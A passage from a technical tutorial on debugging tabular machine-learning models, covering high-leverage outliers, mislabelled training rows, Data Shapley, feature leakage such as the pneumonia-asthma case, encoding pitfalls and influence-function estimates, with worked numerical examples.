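A search for large prediction errors would pass over it. The bent line predicts 18.92 for the faulty row, whose label is 18, so its residual is only −0.92. The largest residual, +6.70, belongs to the correct row at $x=8$. The reason is leverage, which measures how strongly a training example can pull the fitted model because its feature values are extreme:

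$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2}.$$

Leverage can't exceed 1, and here it averages 0.22. The faulty row's leverage is 0.994, which means that raising its label by 1 would raise its own prediction by 0.994. Refitting without the row exposes it immediately, because the other eight rows predict 180 at $x=90$. (An influence function would miss most of this change, since it alters the row's weight only slightly.)

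Checking the column alone can also miss the error. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the error inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. The 90 is only 2.66 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule misses it. In a table of nine rows, no value can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n\approx2.67$ standard deviations from the mean. A rule based on quartiles works better. The quartiles are 3 and 7, and the usual cutoff is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the difference between them, which is 13, so the rule flags the 90.

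*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) proposes measuring attributions against the median of the reference rows instead of the mean. The median of $x$ is 5 with or without the typing error, so the attribution is +0.35, the same as after cleaning the background, but the bent model still needs fixing. The paper's example is a model that returns $-x$, or $-x-1000$ if $x$ is above 0.99, for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At $x=0.8$, the attribution is +9.7 relative to the mean output and −0.3 relative to the median. No input is unusual, so a histogram of $x$ would not reveal the problem.

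Decision trees respond differently, because how they split the training rows depends only on the order of the values. The 90 is still the largest of the nine, so a fully grown tree makes the same predictions for the first eight rows. But the last split moves from 8.5 to 49, so a new row with $x=9$ gets a prediction of 16 instead of 18. Outlying labels are a bigger problem for trees than outlying feature values, since a leaf's prediction may be the average of only a few rows. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how far Shapley values could shift if a few extra rows with unknown labels fell into the leaves. This gives an interval for each attribution, and if the interval includes zero, a wrong sign is weak evidence of a problem.

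### Error or rare case

If the ninth row had really been $x=90$ and $y=180$, the slope would be 2, the mean 14 and the attribution at $x=8$ −12. That attribution would be correct because 8 would be far below the mean. A genuine extreme row can therefore reverse an attribution's sign, just as an error can.

The row could also be correct, with $x=90$ and $y=18$, for example if $x$ is a drug dose and the response levels off at high doses. In that case the straight line is the wrong model, and deleting the row would remove the only evidence of this.

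The best way to decide is to find a specific mistake that would produce the recorded value, then check whether undoing it makes the rest of the row fit. Here 90 is 9 with an extra zero, and the row's label of 18 fits the pattern in the other rows if the value is 9. An investigator who can't find such a mistake has to go back to the source document or the person who recorded the value.

Checking outliers one by one takes time, but some researchers do it. In *Diagnosis model for assessing chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension in high-altitude pulmonary embolism* (2025), the team flagged outliers with the quartile rule, assessed each one individually and removed only measurement errors. *Explainability Challenges in Medical AI* (2026) points out that an unusual heart tracing may be a sign of a rare arrhythmia, and recommends comparing explanations before and after removing outliers.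 That comparison shows how much the explanations depend on the outliers, which helps to decide which rows to check first, but it can't show whether a row is wrong.

### Why feature attributions hide wrong labels

The linear formula uses the coefficient, the feature value and the background mean, but not the row's label, so two rows with the same features get the same attributions even if one is mislabelled. The same is true of any method that explains a prediction from only the model and its inputs. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of mislabelled images don't reveal the wrong labels either.

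A wrong label affects feature attributions only by changing the fitted model, and it may not change the part of the model that determines them. If the label at $x=5$ in the clean nine rows is mistyped as $y=100$ instead of 10, the slope is still 2 and every attribution is unchanged, because that row is at the mean of $x$. But every prediction rises by 10 and the row's residual is 80, so an ordinary search for large errors easily finds it.

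Randomly flipped labels do change attributions, but they mostly shrink them all together. If each yes-or-no label has a probability $p$ of being flipped, a true risk of $q$ appears as

$$\tilde q=p+(1-2p)\,q.$$

A sensible feature ranking is poor evidence that the labels are clean. If 10% of labels are flipped, a risk of 5% appears as 14% and a risk of 60% as 58%. Differences in risk shrink by a fifth, but the order of the patients stays the same, and with enough data the ranking of the features should too. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole training table as input. With 35% of the labels flipped in synthetic tables, the network ranked cases as well as before, and the informative features stayed at the top of the feature ranking.

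Label flips that depend on the features do more harm than random ones. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) added errors to 15 real tables and tested 22 kinds of model. Flipping up to 40% of labels at random only modestly reduced the performance of one boosted-tree model designed to tolerate noise. Flipping 7% of labels, mainly for one class within a group such as poor or elderly people, cut a neural network's ranking score by 4.4% on average. The benchmark measured accuracy and fairness but not changes in attributions.

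*Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (2024) looked at attributions in a smaller experiment. It used a table with about 250 stroke cases and relabelled 25 two-year-olds as being at risk of a stroke. A random forest retrained on this data performed almost as well as before, but gender replaced body mass index as the second most important feature according to SHAP. Small children have a low body mass index, so the false cases probably weakened its link with stroke. Retraining alone can also swap features of similar importance, so one changed rank is only weak evidence that the wrong labels caused the change.

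Errors concentrated in one group can be visible without scoring any rows. In an experiment in *TREX* (2020), 83 of the 98 seventeen-year-olds in an income table had flipped labels. Errors like these should produce a jump in the age curve at 17.

Random errors in the features can reorder attributions even when the labels are correct. In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) predicted dementia from the diagnosis codes of 6,794 patients, then switched 5% of the codes at random. The ten largest logistic regression coefficients all shrank. One fell from 0.826 to 0.047, while another fell only from 0.745 to 0.638 and moved from fifth to first among the ten.

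The likely explanation is that some conditions are much rarer than others. If 1% of patients have a condition and 5% of entries are flipped, about 5.9% of patients are recorded as having it, but only about one in six of them does. The coefficient shrinks to roughly a sixth of its true size. If half the patients have the condition, the same error rate shrinks the coefficient by only about a tenth.

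How much noise changes an explanation also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores how stable SHAP explanations are when a telecom company's customer data contains noise, with higher scores meaning more stable. At the highest noise level, a random forest scored 0.92 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.76.

### Data Shapley

To find wrong labels, it makes more sense to score the training rows than the features. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, do this with the Shapley value from the company example. The employees are now training rows, and the profit $V(S)$ is the performance on separate data of a model trained only on the rows in $S$. The Data Shapley value of row $i$ is its average contribution over random orders $\pi$,

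$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\bigr],$$

where $S_\pi^i$ contains the rows that come before $i$. A negative value means that adding the row makes the model worse on average.

A simpler score is the drop in performance after removing one row from the full table. With a thousand rows, removing one often makes no measurable difference. If the table contains two copies of a useful row, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both score zero. Data Shapley also counts what a row contributes to small subsets, where a single wrong label can noticeably reduce performance.

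An exact calculation would require training a model on every possible subset of the training rows. Ghorbani and Zou instead shuffle the rows and add them one at a time, retraining after each addition and crediting the new row with the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on all the rows, they assume the remaining rows add nothing and start a new shuffle. They average each row's credits over many shuffles until the averages stabilize. A faster version replaces each retraining with a single small update to the model's parameters.

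"Data Shapley" tested its method by flipping the labels of 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 clothing pictures. Inspecting the examples from the lowest Data Shapley value upwards would have found the wrong labels sooner than using leave-one-out scores, which worked reasonably well for the flowers but only about as well as random inspection for the emails and clothing.

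Data Shapley also responds to damaged features. Ghorbani and Zou added white noise to 100 of 1,000 pictures of dogs and fish. As the noise increased, the average Shapley value of the noisy pictures fell relative to that of the clean ones.

Low scores are harder to interpret in data with natural faults. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a web image search and scored them by how well they helped a model classify pictures taken by specialists. Deleting the pictures with negative scores and giving more weight to the highest-scoring ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. But a picture could get a negative score because its label was wrong or because it came from an ordinary camera.

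Another test scored 22 British health centres on the data they supplied for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham, patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. Those records may all be correct. A low value is a reason to inspect a row or a source, and deleting it without inspection could remove a genuine group of patients.

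### When low scores identify bad rows

Most criticism of Data Shapley concerns a related task, choosing the best rows for training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* that, in the worst case, the rows with the highest values form the worst possible subset of their size. Redundancy is a more ordinary problem, since near-copies of a useful row get similar values and can fill the top of the list.

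In an example from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, three clients supply training data for a model that is tested on three equally common kinds of case. In the first situation, each client's data covers a different kind, so a model trained on data from any two clients gets two thirds of the cases right. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both cover the same two kinds and client 3 covers the third. Training on data from clients 1 and 2 still gets two thirds right, but training on data from clients 1 and 3 gets everything right. All three clients have a Shapley value of one third in both situations, so the values can't show which pair to choose.

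More encouragingly for debugging, the same paper proves that clean rows get the highest values if replacing a bad row with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever the other rows are. Randomly flipped labels plausibly come close to meeting this condition. But the theorem assumes that the analyst knows how many rows are clean, whereas in practice the analyst has to work down the list and decide where to stop.

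Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain the mixed record. Overall accuracy averages over many kinds of validation example, and a training row may help with some and not others. For a single validation example, a training row is nearly always either helpful or harmful, whichever other rows are present. They therefore calculate a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(u_v)$ for each validation example $v$, which takes almost no extra time because the same trained models supply all the values. Their method, NASH, then builds a set $M$ by repeatedly adding the row that most increases

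$$\sum_v-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(u_v)\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The exponential flattens out, so a row gets little credit for helping with examples that the set already covers.

On unaltered datasets, choosing the rows with the highest Data Shapley values was sometimes no better than choosing at random. When Tian and colleagues added wrong labels to datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs, Data Shapley did better as the share of wrong labels rose. NASH outperformed Data Shapley in both settings.

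The separate values could also help distinguish errors from rare cases, although Tian and colleagues did not test this. They expect a corrupted row to harm nearly every validation example. A genuine but unusual row should harm some and help the few that resemble it. An investigator could therefore start with the rows that help almost no validation examples.

Different scores can also identify different bad rows. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) flips 5% of labels and compares two ways of measuring performance for a model that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours. Scores based on the model's predicted probabilities are better at finding flipped labels, so they suit an audit of the labels. Scores based on its final answers identify the rows that change a prediction, so they suit an investigation of a particular failure. Removing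 those rows also improves accuracy more.

Scoring rows in chunks saves time but can make wrong labels harder to find. *Chunked Data Shapley* (2025) scores chunks of 256 rows. In an income table with 20% of labels flipped, scoring individual rows did almost 12% better when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the data. If the flips are spread at random, each chunk contains about 51 of them, give or take six, so the chunks hardly differ. Chunks make more sense when each one comes from a single clinic or annotator.

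### Label errors in real datasets

Cleanlab, a widely used tool, doesn't need Shapley values. It looks for labels that get a low probability from a model that wasn't trained on them. Keeping the row out of training also solves the leverage problem, since a line fitted without the ninth row misses it by 162. *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (2025) notes that label-error detectors don't cover related errors in several columns of the same row.

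Software that corrects labels automatically can make explanations look better even when its corrections are wrong, because changing labels to agree with the features tends to separate the attributions of positive and negative cases. *Early adverse physiological event detection using commercial wearables* (2024) compared SHAP values before and after such a correction. For fever and shortness of breath, the attributions of the two groups overlapped less afterwards, but this alone doesn't show that the corrections were right.

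These tools can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 page images in the standard benchmark for classifying documents and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label. The best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the test set's labels. If the error rate there is similar, the 1.2% that don't match can include at most about one in nine of the wrong labels, and a search for mismatches would miss the rest.

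The model can do this because many errors follow a pattern. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters. Also, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, possibly with the same wrong label. Data Shapley would have the same difficulty if its validation labels came from the same source, because a training row with a typical wrong label would improve measured performance and get a positive value.

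The validation labels therefore need a separate check by hand. Larson and Leach first had to write definitions of the 16 categories, because the original dataset had none. Once the categories are defined, even a small sample from each is informative. At the error rate they found for letters, a random sample of 20 would contain about six wrong labels, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in a thousand.

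## Leaked, proxy and engineered features

A column can cause problems in a model even if every label and measurement in the table is correct. The column may contain information that won't be available when the model is used, or a script may have built it in a way that distorts its attributions. Searches for outliers and wrong labels usually miss such columns because no single value is wrong.

### What counts as leakage

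*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". A feature leaks if it contains information about the target that won't be available when the model is used. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a rule about time. If a model predicts at time $t$ and the outcome follows at $t+\Delta t$, each training row may contain only values that someone could have read at time $t$, without later updates. A table that meets this condition can't leak, but the condition is hard to meet because hospital staff and businesses constantly update their databases.

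Column names and timestamps can be misleading here. American hospitals attach a "present on admission" flag to diagnosis codes, but the flag is not a safe way to pick out the early ones, because coders assign it after they have assigned the codes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points this out and recommends relying only on the time the record system stored a value.

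A proxy is a feature that stands in for something the table doesn't record, as a postcode can stand in for income. Many proxies are useful and legitimate, but a proxy leaks if it stands in for the outcome or for something that happens after the prediction. Leakage also overlaps with shortcuts such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) counts some shortcuts as leakage because they too make a model look better than it will be in use.

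Rosset's team won a 2008 breast cancer competition partly by noticing that patient numbers fell into separate ranges with different cancer rates. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% of the 414 between 100,000 and 500,000. The rate was 1.7% above 4,000,000, but all 18 cancer patients in that group had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, a range with only three healthy patients. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

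The column would be available in use, since a new patient would also have a number, but it would no longer contain the same information, because nobody numbers new patients according to whether they have cancer. If the ranges had corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, the model could legitimately have used them, though Rosset and colleagues would prefer to give it the region directly.

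Sometimes the features define the outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review, describes many models that detect kidney disease from the same laboratory values doctors use to diagnose it. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* acknowledges the same problem with its own blood pressure readings. These values are available when the model is used, so such a model may help with screening, but its high score isn't evidence that it can predict future disease.

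### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

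The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the average for pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, it would have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

Suppose that asthma patients have a 20% risk of death at home and 6% in intensive care, and that 95% of them go to intensive care. The training data then contains a death rate of

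$$0.95\times 6\%+0.05\times 20\%=6.7\%.$$

If other patients have a risk of 11%, asthma correctly gets a contribution of about −0.54 in log-odds. The model would rate asthma patients as safer than average, when their risk at home is nearly twice that of the others. (These numbers are invented. Caruana and colleagues don't report how often asthma patients went to intensive care or how they fared without it.)

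Asthma acts as a proxy for later treatment, which depends on the risk the model is supposed to predict. None of the checks in the earlier sections would detect this. The attribution is stable, appears in every retrained model, and holds for held-out patients because they received the same care. Asthma isn't a leak, since doctors know about it on admission, or a shortcut, since it does matter in pneumonia.

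Whether this is a defect depends on what the model is used to decide. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the same model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know who will die under existing care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The 1990s team knew several ways to correct the neural networks, such as leaving out the asthma patients or the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked low-risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the asthma coefficient by hand.

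Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with some pairwise feature interactions to data from 14,199 of these patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that went unnoticed in the original project. They suspected that patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

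One check is to compare patients with and without chest pain who received the same level of care. If early treatment explains the lower risk, most of the difference should disappear. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors choose the level of care partly by how ill a patient looks.

Caruana advises keeping such features in and editing the model after training, rather than removing them beforehand, because other features can absorb the effect of a missing one. If asthma were missing from the pneumonia data, for example, the wheezing column could absorb part of its effect, and few people would think to look for it there.

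### Dominant features that exposed a leak

A leaked feature is often easier to spot, because it can be far more important than any other feature. One published model predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.870. The article discussed predictors such as chronic diseases and mental illness, but the full ranking of features was in an appendix. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) reports that five of the top six features in that ranking were common drugs for high blood pressure.

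They suggest that the model may have been finding people who already had the condition but had no diagnosis on record. This case doesn't quite fit the rule about time, because doctors had written the prescriptions before the prediction, so they would be available when the model was used. But the label "new case" probably included people already in treatment. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, gives a similar example in which the health records company Epic used antibiotics as a feature for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the prediction may come too late to help.

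Ramadan and colleagues deliberately built a leaking model to predict deaths in hospital across 422,534 admissions, using only the diagnosis codes that staff finalise after discharge. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used much of the rest of the medical record. The codes with the largest coefficients included cardiac arrest and brain death. In the tree-based models, a do-not-resuscitate order and palliative care ranked near the top.

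Removing any good predictor lowers a model's score, so a drop after removing a suspicious feature does not prove a leak. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted which covid patients would be admitted to intensive care, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when they left out mechanical ventilation. The drop measures how much the model relied on ventilation. Ventilation is a leak because it usually starts after admission to intensive care.

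Some leaks show up as an odd shape in the curve of predicted risk against a feature. In another 2008 competition, contestants had to find hospital patients with pneumonia, and the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. Patients whose only recorded illness was pneumonia were left with records that listed no illness. Logistic regression scored 0.80 when Rosset and colleagues entered the number of illnesses as an ordinary number, and 0.88 when they gave each count its own coefficient, which let the model treat zero separately. A jump that large from such a small change is a warning sign, and so is a curve in which people with no recorded illness have an especially high risk.

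A leak does not always produce one dominant feature. In the same competition, Rosset's team also used software that automatically built features from related tables. With those features, the model reached 0.88 even without the column the team had made to capture the leak, probably because the leak was spread across the automatic features.

### How common leakage is

The best-known count of papers affected by leakage is Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that in May 2024 included 648 papers from 30 fields. The count can't be read as a rate because the list collects reviews that found errors. Most of the errors are in how researchers tested their models, such as having no separate test set, and only 7 of the 41 reviews mention illegitimate features.

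Attributions can't be expected to reveal testing errors. Roth (2026) measured such errors on 2,047 datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Choosing among models by their test results raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average, whereas scaling the features before splitting the data changed it by 0.005 at most. In both cases the features were legitimate, so a feature ranking could look normal.

Ramadan and colleagues give the more useful figure for leaked features. They reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the successors of MIMIC-II. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes, although the MIMIC documentation warns against it. Some of those codes describe chronic conditions that doctors would already have known about, so the review shows how common the practice is but not how much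 it inflated each result.

### Encoded and derived columns

Legitimate information can also produce odd attributions if a script encodes it awkwardly. One-hot encoding replaces a category with several yes-or-no columns, usually leaving out one category as the reference. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) explains a model that predicts which telephone customers will leave. Length of membership ranked first, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.573. Two-year contracts scored 0.448 and one-year contracts 0.199, so it is unclear whether contract type matters more than length of membership. The two scores add up to 0.647, but this sum can overstate the attribution of contract type as a whole.

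An invented linear model shows why. Half the customers pay monthly, a quarter have one-year contracts and a quarter have two-year contracts. Its coefficients are −1 for a one-year contract and −2 for a two-year contract.

| Customer | One-year column | Two-year column | Contract as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| One-year | −0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Two-year | +0.25 | −1.50 | −1.25 |
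| Mean absolute attribution | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two columns' averages add up to 1.125, 50% more than the correct 0.75. A one-year customer also gets +0.50 for not having a two-year contract, which looks strange on its own. As with correlated features, the check is to add up the signed attributions of a category's columns for each customer before averaging.

Derived columns are harder to notice. In Roy's data, the total a customer has paid is almost exactly the number of months times the monthly charge. Removing this column lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, yet it ranked ninth among the features. Roy concludes that SHAP overstates the column's importance. But as with the duplicated temperature readings earlier, the fitted model may use a column it doesn't need.

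Roy proposes flagging any column that a few others predict with an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the column that prompted this rule, the product of months and monthly charge gives an $R^2$ of 0.9991. But the correlations in Roy's audit imply that an ordinary linear regression on the two separate columns would reach only about 0.89 and so fail to flag it.

Target encoding, which replaces a category with its average outcome, can turn a harmless column into a leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) notes that the average may include the row's own label. If only one patient comes from a postcode, the average is that patient's outcome. Leaving out the row's own label doesn't fully solve this. Suppose 5 of 10 patients from a postcode died. Each patient who died gets 4/9 and each survivor gets 5/9, so the column still separates them perfectly, but with the higher value for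 survivors. To avoid this, CatBoost, a tree-based method, puts the rows in random order and averages only the outcomes of earlier rows. One test for the leak is to shuffle the labels, rebuild the column and retrain. If the column still dominates, it contains the labels.

Other common constructions leave their own traces.

| Construction | Symptom | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary integer codes | A zigzag curve, or a steady slope across unrelated categories | Clinics A and C have a risk of 10% and B has 30%. With codes A=1, B=2, C=3, a fitted line is flat. With A=1, C=2, B=3, it puts C 10 points above A. | Shuffle the codes and refit |
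| Ratio with a tiny denominator | One huge attribution, and the same sign for everyone else | 999 people have a debt-to-income ratio of 0.2. One has an income of 1 and a ratio of 10,000. The mean rises to 10.2, far above every ordinary value. | Sort the rows by denominator, then refit with the two parts as separate columns |
| Clipping | A jump at the column's highest value | A script lowers all larger incomes to 100,000. Ten people who earn exactly that have a 5% risk and 90 who earn more have 2%, so all get 2.3%. | Count the rows at the maximum and look up their raw values |
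| Mixed units | Two separate bands of attributions | One clinic records 80 kg as 176 pounds. At 0.01 per unit, its patients score 0.96 too high. | Compare medians by source and look for a known ratio, here 2.2 |
| Different processing in training and use | The same person gets different attributions | Training code scales age with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so 90 becomes 2. Live code uses that day's patients, with 85 and 5, and 90 becomes 1. | Run one raw record through both versions of the code |

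The telephone data can lead to the last of these mistakes. Eleven new customers have a blank space instead of a total paid. Software that expects a number will often treat the blank as missing, and many analysts then drop those rows. Their model is therefore trained without any customers in their first month, but the company's live system will have to score such customers, and whatever number it fills in will affect their attributions.

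### Raw features and automatic checks

Caruana recommends training an additive model on raw features before any feature engineering. Features that experts have simplified hide detail, though they can seem easier to interpret. In the 1990s, medical experts divided the pneumonia patients' ages into ranges such as 64–68 and 84–88. The 2015 model used exact ages and showed small jumps in risk at 67 and 86, each of which falls inside one of those ranges. Using the experts' ranges for all the continuous features also lowered the AUC by about 0.01.

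Software can find some problematic columns before anyone trains a model. *The Data Linter* (Hynes and Sculley, 2017) introduced a tool that inspects a dataset for likely problems and suggests ways to transform features for a given type of model. In *Data Smells in Public Datasets*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2021) checked 25 datasets by hand for warning signs and found correlated features in 19, integer codes that imply a false order in 12, unique identifiers in 11 and unknown units in 9. They chose the datasets by popularity, so the counts may not apply to company or hospital data.

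A data smell is a reason to inspect the data, but many are harmless. Shome and colleagues didn't measure how often one led to a faulty model. These checks are easy to run, but they can't detect the most serious leaks, because a leaked feature such as a column for brain death can contain only valid zeros and ones.

### Features that look wrong and are valid

An analyst who deletes every surprising feature will lose real information. In a second study in the same paper, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis, so they were already getting regular care from medical staff once or twice a week.

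The jump in pneumonia risk at 67 might also be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early. They are less sure about the jump at 86, where doctors may treat patients differently or the model may be fitting noise. They propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. That would help rule out noise, but if doctors do treat older patients differently, the jump would probably appear in both samples.

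Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers need to explain how each predictor affects the outcome over time. Statistics can still suggest leakage, as the number of illnesses did in the pneumonia competition, but confirming it requires someone who knows how the data were produced. Ramadan and colleagues advise defining the moment of prediction first, then checking with clinicians and database staff whether each value is known by then. They also want papers to state where each type of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

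Those conversations can change the verdict on a feature in either direction. In Ramadan's experiment, the code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye was the 17th most important feature in one model of hospital deaths, though the injury has no obvious connection with dying. The researchers suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is stable enough for them to matter, which would make the code a sensible sign of low risk. But it is still a leak, because staff finalise it after discharge along with all the other codes.

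## Tracing an odd result to training examples

When the columns and records look sound, an investigator can work backwards from the odd prediction, coefficient or attribution to find which training examples would change it if removed or corrected. Data Shapley doesn't identify these examples directly, because it scores each row by its effect on overall performance.

The exact way to measure a training example's effect on a result is to remove the example, retrain the model in the same way and compute the result again. Doing this for each of 1,000 rows takes 1,000 retrainings, and testing every possible set of ten rows would take about $2.6\times10^{23}$. Removing one row at a time may also reveal little. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that training sets often contain millions of examples, and that leaving out one rarely changes the model's overall behaviour much. In a neural network, the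 change can easily be smaller than the random difference between two training runs on the same data.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, where $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures the model's error on example $z_i$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the new parameters minimise

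$$\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The gradient of the average loss was zero at the old parameters, so at the new ones it is about $H\Delta$. The extra weight on $z$ adds $\varepsilon\nabla L(z)+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z)\,\Delta$. At the new minimum everything must add up to zero:

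$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z)+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z)\,\Delta\approx0.$$

The last term multiplies two small quantities, so the influence function leaves it out:

$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Up-weighting $z$ therefore moves the parameters at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, any quantity $q$ that depends smoothly on the parameters then changes by about

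$$\frac1n\,\nabla q^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

The analyst can compute $H^{-1}\nabla q$ once for each odd result, and each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product. For a network with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so software has to approximate it. The derivation also needs a loss with second derivatives, so it doesn't apply directly to decision trees, whose splits change in jumps.

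### From predictions to attributions

The simplest choice for $q$ is the model's confidence in one prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a training example a positive score if removing it would lower that confidence and a negative score if removal would raise it. When the prediction is wrong, the examples with high positive scores supported the mistake, so they are the ones to inspect.

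To trace an odd attribution, the analyst uses the attribution itself as $q$. In a linear model the attribution is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, and its gradient with respect to $\beta_j$ is $x_j-\mu_j$. The estimated change in the attribution is therefore $x_j-\mu_j$ times the estimated change in the coefficient. If the background data stays fixed, the same training examples rank highest for every row's attribution to that feature. In a non-linear model, the ranking can differ from row to row.

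This covers only the change in the model. If the background comes from the training table, removing an example also shifts the mean $\mu_j$, which changes the attribution again.

The chain rule works for any differentiable quantity, but researchers have mostly tested influence estimates on predictions, losses and measures of bias. Their accuracy for attributions is largely unknown. Bacha and George combine the two kinds of explanation in the opposite direction, by asking which pixels of a training image made it influential. Their influence score is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients for a training image and a test image, which avoids computing the Hessian. They measure how this score changes with each pixel of the training image. For a training image of a person and a dog, the person's region mattered for a test image of a person, and the dog's region for a test image of a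 dog.

They also work through a small regression in which the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ and only one training row has a non-zero $x_2$. For a test case with $x_1=0$, they attribute the whole prediction to that row, and within the row to its $x_2$ value. In tabular data, such a method could identify a single suspicious cell.

### Influence in the nine-row example

The nine-row dataset from the section on outliers shows how badly the estimate can fail. In one row, someone typed $x=90$ instead of 9, which lowered the fitted slope from 2 to 0.117. The other eight rows lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2, so removing the faulty row raises the slope by 1.88.

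For a least-squares slope, the influence estimate of removing row $i$ is

$$-\frac{(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\hat y_i)}{\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2}=-\frac{76\times(-0.925)}{6540}\approx0.011,$$

which is too small by a factor of 175. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, recall a standard result from statistics, that in linear regression the exact change is the influence estimate divided by one minus the row's leverage. The faulty row's leverage is 0.994, and dividing by the remaining 0.0057 gives 1.88.

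The missing factor comes from the term that the derivation dropped. The influence function divides by the curvature of the loss, calculated with the faulty row still in the data. The sum in the denominator is 6,540 with that row and 42 without it, so almost all of the apparent certainty about the slope comes from the faulty row.

| Row removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Exact change in slope |
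|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ (correct) | 0.137 | −0.0129 | −0.0149 |
| $x=8$ (correct) | 0.117 | +0.0062 | +0.0070 |
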